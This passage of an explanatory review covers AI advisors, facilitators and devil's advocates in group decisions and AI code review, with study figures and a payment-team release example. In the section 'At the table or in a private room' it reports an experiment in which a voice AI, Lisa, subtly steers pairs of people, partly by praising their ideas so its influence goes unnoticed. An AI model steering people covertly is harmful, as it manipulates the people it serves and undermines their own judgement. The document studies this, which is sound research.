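| Córdova and colleagues | Guided the discussion | 33% | 57% |
| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | Guided the discussion | 31% | 23% |
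| Zercher and colleagues | Recommended, knowing all the facts | 28% | 68% |
| Zercher and colleagues | Recommended, knowing some of them | 28% | 29% |

We can't tell from the table which role is better, because the tasks, models and scoring differed. But it shows that the value of a recommendation depended on what information the AI had. When Alex had all the information, it recommended the best pilot, and a team that always followed it would have been right every time. These teams did better than teams without AI but worse than the AI alone.

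When Alex knew only some of the facts, it recommended a weaker pilot, for the same reason that the people preferred one. Teams followed this advice only 41% of the time, compared with 79% when Alex knew everything. They were right to be suspicious, but after rejecting a bad recommendation they still had to work out which pilot to choose. Eight of these teams chose the best pilot, and in each of them at least one member had preferred that pilot before the discussion.

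These teams rejected useful information along with the bad advice. They mentioned 58% of the private facts, compared with 39% in teams without AI, and spent a lot of time on facts that only Alex had. Yet their decisions were no better. Zercher and colleagues suspect that people doubted Alex's facts because no colleague could confirm them. Participants trusted this version less, although both versions gave them accurate facts about the pilots.

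The three engineers' AI advisor has read the code and the test results but has no information about the bank's update, the alarm or the bank's missing replies. It would probably recommend releasing, which would confirm what everybody already thinks. With all three private reasons, it could easily give better advice, but the engineers would have to bring those reasons out first, and by then they might not need the recommendation.

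### Arguing the other side

An AI can also play devil's advocate by questioning whatever the group is about to decide. The role is hard for a colleague, who may have to defend a view they don't hold and annoy someone senior.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested this with 96 people in groups of four. The researchers assigned three members of each group to be senior and one to be junior. In one version, the AI asked a question that challenged the majority after every eight messages. In the other, the junior member could also privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own, so the other members couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

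The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. When the AI relayed a junior member's objections, participation increased, but junior members felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding who had objected didn't protect them as the researchers had expected. With the source hidden, the group might also dismiss a colleague's real concern as another of the AI's own remarks. If the on-call engineer's warning about the bank reached the team this way, nobody would know that it came from the person who had seen the bank fail.

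The experiment examined people's experience, not whether they decided correctly. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups of four, also looked at satisfaction. The results are hard to reconcile with those of Yan and colleagues, whose contrarian AI made people feel less safe but improved their individual rankings afterwards. Participants in Yan's study didn't know that the person disagreeing with them might be an AI, and people may take objections less personally when they know they come from software.

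A devil's advocate that doesn't know the answer will also challenge good decisions. The payment team is right on 80 of 100 releases, so four out of five challenges would be to a correct decision. With only two options, the AI helps only if the share of wrong decisions the team reverses is more than four times the share of right ones it reverses. For example, if the AI's objections led the team to reverse 30% of its wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones, the team would correct six mistakes and make four new ones. If the team instead reversed 10% of its right decisions, it would make eight new mistakes, two more than it corrected.

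The objection therefore has to lead to something the team can check. "Have you considered waiting?" could be asked about any release, so it gives the team nothing specific to check. Asking "What happens if the bank takes the money and doesn't reply?" can prompt the on-call engineer to share what they know, and if nobody knows the answer, the team can run a test.

A group can also have an AI advisor and an AI devil's advocate at once. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues) examines this combination because groups don't always make good use of an AI's recommendations. The devil's advocate could be useful when a recommendation matches what everybody already thinks, since nobody would otherwise have a reason to question it.

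### At the table or in a private room

An AI's influence may also depend on where it appears. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs hold video discussions with a voice AI called Lisa, which tried to steer them subtly. In one arrangement, Lisa had a place at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed at the edge until somebody invited it in. In the third, it was not in the shared call, but each person could consult it in a private room.

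When Lisa was at the table, people questioned it together. When it took one person's side, that person sometimes spoke up for the other's view to keep the discussion fair. But they were also polite to it. They asked for its opinion during pauses, even when they already agreed with each other, which gave it more chances to influence them. Some said they would have been blunter if their partner hadn't been watching.

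Keeping Lisa at the edge gave people time to form their own ideas first, and more people preferred this arrangement than either of the other two. But many pairs invited Lisa in early, out of curiosity, and then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion.

When people consulted Lisa privately, they used it to prepare arguments against each other. One participant asked it for an argument that would "destroy" a partner's reasoning. People brought only the parts of its advice that suited them back to the discussion, and sometimes said that Lisa supported their side when it might not have. They also overlooked its attempts to steer them, because it began by praising their ideas. In one case, two people had agreed on cultural experiences for a school, but after consulting Lisa separately they came back talking about trade.

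The participants didn't report that Lisa had influenced their final decisions more in one arrangement than in another. The experiment had 18 pairs and no right answers, so it can't show which arrangement leads to better decisions. But it suggests that private use makes an AI's influence harder for colleagues to see.

This seems at odds with the hiring experiment, in which private facilitators did as well as a shared one. But those facilitators had no view to promote, and people couldn't ask them for arguments to use against others. Participants still preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight measures, and some of those with private ones disliked not seeing the same messages as everyone else. The case for a shared AI is stronger when it recommends answers, because colleagues can check what it said.

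### Before and after the facts are out

None of these experiments compared groups with a facilitator to groups with an advisor on the same task. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes close, comparing an AI that proposes a move, one that comments on a person's own plan and one that acts for the person. But the players were negotiating against each other, so they had no joint judgement to make.

A direct test could use the three engineers' problem, in which everyone starts by favouring the wrong option. Some teams would have no AI, some a facilitator, some an advisor that knows only what is in the code, and some an advisor that reads the discussion and updates its recommendation as facts come up. The last condition matters because current models can easily both facilitate and advise, and a facilitator's summary can already amount to a recommendation. The researchers should score majority votes as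 well as unanimous ones, to separate better decisions from greater agreement.

Until someone runs that test, the choice depends mainly on where the missing information is. If the deciding fact is in the code, an advisor may find it, but asking the engineers won't help if none of them has noticed it. If the on-call engineer remembers the fact, the advisor can't use it until she mentions it. When the team doesn't know which case applies, it makes sense to ask the engineers what they know first. The AI could ask each engineer for one reason to wait, post the three answers for everyone to see, and only then say whether it would release.

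## What has been measured in engineering teams?

Software engineers measured group judgement long before they had AI advisors, mostly by counting the defects that reviewers found in each other's work. In early studies, they tested whether reviewers do better by talking or by reading separately, which also matters for deciding how an AI should take part.

### Do reviewers need to meet?

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the software inspection, a formal review in which engineers with set roles prepare alone and then meet to go through the work. Many companies adopted it, partly because they believed people notice things in a meeting that none of them would notice alone. Lawrence Votta tested this belief at AT&T in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993). Only about 4% of the defects first came up in the meeting, and the engineers had found nearly all the others while preparing.

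*Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) compares two controlled experiments, one run by Adam Porter and the other by Philip Johnson. Groups that met did not find significantly more defects than groups whose members read separately and merged their lists. Meetings did help to remove reports of defects that weren't there.

If two readers each find half the defects and their misses are unrelated, the merged list contains 75% of the defects. Only one person needs to find a defect, as long as the others can confirm it, so the result probably doesn't extend to decisions that are hard to check, such as choosing an architecture.

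Most teams have since replaced inspections with code review, which usually involves no meeting. An AI can join as another reviewer. It should help even if it is no better than the human reviewers, because merging their lists of defects adds any that only the AI found.

### What AI reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI had to name that bug among its five most serious comments, without knowing that the change contained one. The best model released by July 2026, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. The best one from February found 47.7%.

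Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the AI found 79.6% of these. The reviewers had missed the other half, which were discovered later. The AI found 64.2% of those, so it could have added a lot to the original reviews. We can't use these figures to compare the AI's accuracy with people's, because of how Yang and colleagues selected the bugs: people had found all of the first half and none of the second. The score also doesn't account for false alarms.

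On 800 changes from a large company's private code, the AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse. Bugs there more often depended on facts outside the change. The AI reviewers also sometimes trusted a misleading description of the change, and they spent most of their effort reading code rather than running it. An AI reviewing the payment team's retry feature could likewise accept a misleading description of how the bank's system behaves.

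*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) studied false alarms using programs with planted bugs. AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. But when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they also rejected 16% of the correct ones.

Suppose ten of every 100 changes are buggy. At these rates, the AI would flag nearly all ten, along with about 14 of the 90 good changes, so only 41% of the changes it flagged would be buggy. Almost all the changes it approved would be good. The team would therefore need its own judgement mainly for flagged changes, to separate real bugs from false alarms, which inspection meetings were good at.

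People and AI also suggest different improvements. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It raised many other issues, and about 40% of these were meaningful. With so little overlap, a merged list should contain more useful suggestions than either list alone, provided that people still review the code themselves.

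### Reviewers looked where the AI pointed

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared code review with and without an AI-generated review as a starting point. They planted 48 problems, ranging from misleading comments to errors in logic, in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. Each developer worked under up to three conditions: with no AI, starting from a GPT-4 review they could edit, cut or extend, and starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as AI output.

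| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they were given | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues they kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found 50% of the problems both with these reviews and without AI. If they had found their 50% independently of GPT-4 and then merged the two lists, they would have found about 71%.

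The developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on lines it had already flagged. They added about 4.7 issues of their own (the total minus the issues they kept from the review), compared with the 7.7 that developers found without AI. So they still looked for other issues, but less widely. On one program, three developers without AI raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three with GPT-4's review raised three.

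With 24 reviews in each condition, the results are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. Even a doubling would raise the chance of finding one only from 50% to about 67%, so the developers probably lost some of the benefit of a second reader. Part of the shortfall may also come from problems that are hard for both people and AI.

The extra issues in the longer reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, with averages of 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the other issues people found, and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 found. Reviewers saved no time with either kind of AI review, because they had to check each comment against the code.

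GPT-4 is now an old model, and today's AI reviewers are closer to the one in the third condition, where people found everything because the AI had already found it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the developers' reviews independent of the AI's, which is what makes merging the two lists useful, but the experiment didn't test this approach.

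Developers may not like that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), engineers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that gave them an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Overall they preferred the review at the start, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

A small change in how a tool displays advice can also affect how long people spend on a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments at Meta with an AI that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. Meta then collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author, and the delay disappeared.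 Experiments on working engineers are rare, but these measured time and not whether the reviewers made better decisions.

### Explanations and agreement

How much an AI explains may also affect how often reviewers agree with it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a library of Python algorithms. Participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation for every change. For some changes they also saw its review comments, and for others the comments plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

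People agreed with the AI's recommendation 67% of the time when it came alone, 89% with comments, and 77% with comments and detailed explanations. Yet they said they trusted the AI most when it gave detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to disagree with. All the participants who expressed doubts about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version. However, the difference between 89% and 77% could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

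The AI's recommendations always matched the project maintainers' actual decisions, so agreeing was always correct by that standard. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, and the comments might be just as persuasive when the AI is wrong. A programming error also made some changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than with another, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

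### Why adoption isn't correctness

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't tell who was right, so they count how often developers act on advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested, but only 16.6% of what AI reviewers suggested.

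A suggestion counted as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change remained in the merged version. If a developer agreed that there was a bug but fixed it differently, the suggestion did not count as adopted.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the AI may well have been right that there was a problem. The rest were unnecessary, not to the developer's taste, postponed or supposedly already fixed. Most AI comments get no reply, and nobody knows how many of the ignored suggestions were good.

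AI reviewers also suggested code more often, in 57% of the conversations they started, compared with 21% for human reviewers. Multiplying the totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, but developers had to read or ignore another 73,000 or so from AI. A reviewer who makes a suggestion only when fairly sure will have a higher adoption rate than one who mentions every possibility, even if both understand the code equally well.

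People may adopt a colleague's suggestion for reasons unrelated to its quality. The colleague can often block the merge, may take offence, and will keep working with them. Knowing the source can also affect the choice without such pressures. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for a security flaw, both written by AI models. They then told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said they did so because of the label, but most ignored the information.

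People can also adopt bad advice. On average, adopted AI suggestions made code slightly more complex, while adopted human suggestions made it slightly simpler. An adoption rate counts accepted good and bad advice together, so it can't replace the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

The rate also varies with the tool and the measure. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a company study in which developers resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, although changes took longer to close. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments by AI review tools on GitHub. Comments were more likely to lead to changes when they were short, included code, referred to specific lines and came from a tool that someone had deliberately triggered. Deliberate triggering may matter only because people who ask for advice are readier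 to take it. About 88% of the comments came from a single tool, so the results are weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

Adoption rates also miss human reviewers' attempts to understand the code. Over 95% of the AI comments in Zhong and colleagues' data pointed out defects or proposed improvements. When people reviewed code that other people had written, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. A question like that contains nothing to adopt, but on the payment team it might lead the on-call engineer to mention the bank.

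### More changes for each reviewer

AI can affect code review more by writing code than by reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more changes than before because the total number of changes had tripled. But if the total and the review shares are measured from the same starting point, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

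Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled, while the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked. Anyone who sees the approval later, including a second reviewer deciding whether to look closely, can't tell which happened.

Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes. That is reassuring, but developers undo a change only when they notice a problem serious enough to justify it, so this figure wouldn't capture slower harms, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

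In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at another large software company what had changed, interviewing 24 developers and surveying 2,590. Of those who answered, 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Reviewing felt less like mentoring to 62%, while 19% disagreed. More also agreed than disagreed that code authors now discussed designs with them less before submitting a change, so the AI had reduced conversation that takes place outside the review itself.

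People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with the heaviest loads are the most likely to turn to AI. In the interviews, one developer said of impatient code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another found AI socially useful because a reviewer can tell the author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me".

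Nearly half of the respondents with experience of AI review worried at least half the time that, after relying on the AI, their own review was insufficient. The strategy respondents most often picked as helpful was for authors to review their own changes, with or without AI, before asking a colleague. Only 9% of those invited responded, and Newman and colleagues recorded opinions of the strategies but did not measure whether the strategies worked.

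Adding an AI reviewer may attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that people submitted more changes just after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, but later submitted fewer than in projects without it. Changes from bots grew in number and size.

It is unclear whether people generally check AI-written code less than human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the AI-written changes merged in its sample of GitHub projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. The trend at the company with the output target was the opposite.

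Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written changes received independent review either more or less often than human-written ones, depending on who counted as a reviewer. A developer who asks an AI to write a change and then reads it could be counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which looked at open-source AI research projects, found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

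Agarwal and colleagues then studied what practitioners believe. They used language models to label 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then built a map of 67 proposed causes and effects from them. For example, many writers think that heavier loads make reviews shallower, and that shallow reviews leave engineers less able to review well later. The writers clearly disagreed on only a few points, including whether automated review improves code quality. The map is a useful list of hypotheses, but an opinion's popularity isn't evidence that it is true, and some of the posts may be AI-written.

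### Developers misjudged their own speed

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives reason to be cautious about such impressions.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) describes how 16 developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

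The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they no longer wanted to work without AI, so the follow-up probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

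The developers' mistake in 2025 is still instructive because they were experts working on their own projects, and time is much easier to observe than the quality of a decision. If they could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, a team's feeling that the AI improves its releases is weak evidence that it does.

### One person with AI, or two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports the largest experiment on teams in product development. In it, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for new consumer products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had produced them.

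Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. In the 2025 working paper, which had slightly fewer participants, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

The experiment also tested adding AI to a team that keeps all its members, although most readers have taken it as a result about replacing a colleague. Giving pairs AI raised the average quality of their proposals by 0.15 standard deviations, while adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised it by only 0.02. However, pairs with AI were more likely than the others to produce one of the very best proposals.

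Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. The AI seems to have supplied some of the general knowledge of the other profession that the missing colleague would have had. It is unlikely to have supplied what only that colleague knew, such as why a particular supplier had let the company down. Experts rated how good the proposals looked, since nobody could check whether the products would have sold.

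### Teams that build AI

Engineers at AI companies use the strongest models and work on tasks that their employers measure closely. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Within that average, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users.

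Completing a task differs from giving advice, and a failed task is often easier to notice than a bad recommendation. But if the AI's advice were as uneven as its task performance, a single rule for how far to trust it would be wrong for much of the work. Under the assumptions used earlier, an AI has to be right about 70% of the time before its advice helps people who are right 80% of the time. The AI's success rate is above that threshold on one kind of task and below it on the other, and a team that learned to trust the AI on the first kind could easily carry that trust over to the second.

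Judging research plans is even harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with those labels 77% of the time.

We can work out what would happen if people with that accuracy received the model's advice. The table uses the average hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20%.

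| Before advice | Share of pairs | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.77 × 0.60 = 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Only the person right | 0.77 × 0.40 = 30.8% | 30.8% × 0.80 = 24.6% |
| Only the AI right | 0.23 × 0.60 = 13.8% | 13.8% × 0.34 = 4.7% |
| Both wrong | 0.23 × 0.40 = 9.2% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75.5% |

The advice would correct 4.7 mistakes in every 100 pairs and cause 6.2, lowering people's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, from 77% to 75.5%. The AI would have to be right about 66% of the time for its advice not to lower accuracy.

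This calculation assumes that people and the AI make unrelated errors, and that researchers choosing between proposals would follow advice as often as people did in studies of skin lesions and hotel reviews. Researchers might follow it less often, which would reduce both its benefit and its harm. The 77% is an estimate of agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better. With only 92 pairs, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

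Newer models don't necessarily do better. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance. By the same calculation, the loss would be nearly four points if an advisor were right half the time. These models are far better than their predecessors at writing code and proving theorems, where they can check their answers, so a team can't assume that a generally capable AI will also be good at choosing what to work on.

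### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned an AI advisor to some engineering teams and not others, then scored each team's joint decisions. Tufano and colleagues scored individual reviewers. The studies of GitHub and of the company with the output target covered real teams, but nobody knew which decisions were right. METR randomised the use of AI but measured time. The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closest, but its teams were pairs who had just met, and they were inventing products rather than making decisions that later events could prove wrong.

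The size of such a trial may be one reason nobody has run it. On the earlier assumptions, an AI that is right 85% of the time would raise the payment team's accuracy from 80% to 83.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 2,000 decisions with the AI and another 2,000 without it. A team that makes two important release decisions a week would take almost 40 years to make that many. Researchers would need more decisions if those made by the same team tend to be right or wrong together.

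Using old changes would make this feasible. Yang and colleagues have already collected changes whose bugs were discovered later, and researchers could add others that caused no trouble. Fifty teams could make the 4,000 decisions by judging 80 changes each, half of them with an AI advisor. At 15 minutes per change, each team would need 20 hours.

However, strangers judging an unfamiliar project would know nothing about it that the AI couldn't also read, so the trial would leave out the main thing colleagues can add. The teams would have to judge old changes to their own systems. Their members would need to have worked there long enough to know how the systems behave, but have joined too recently to remember what went wrong.
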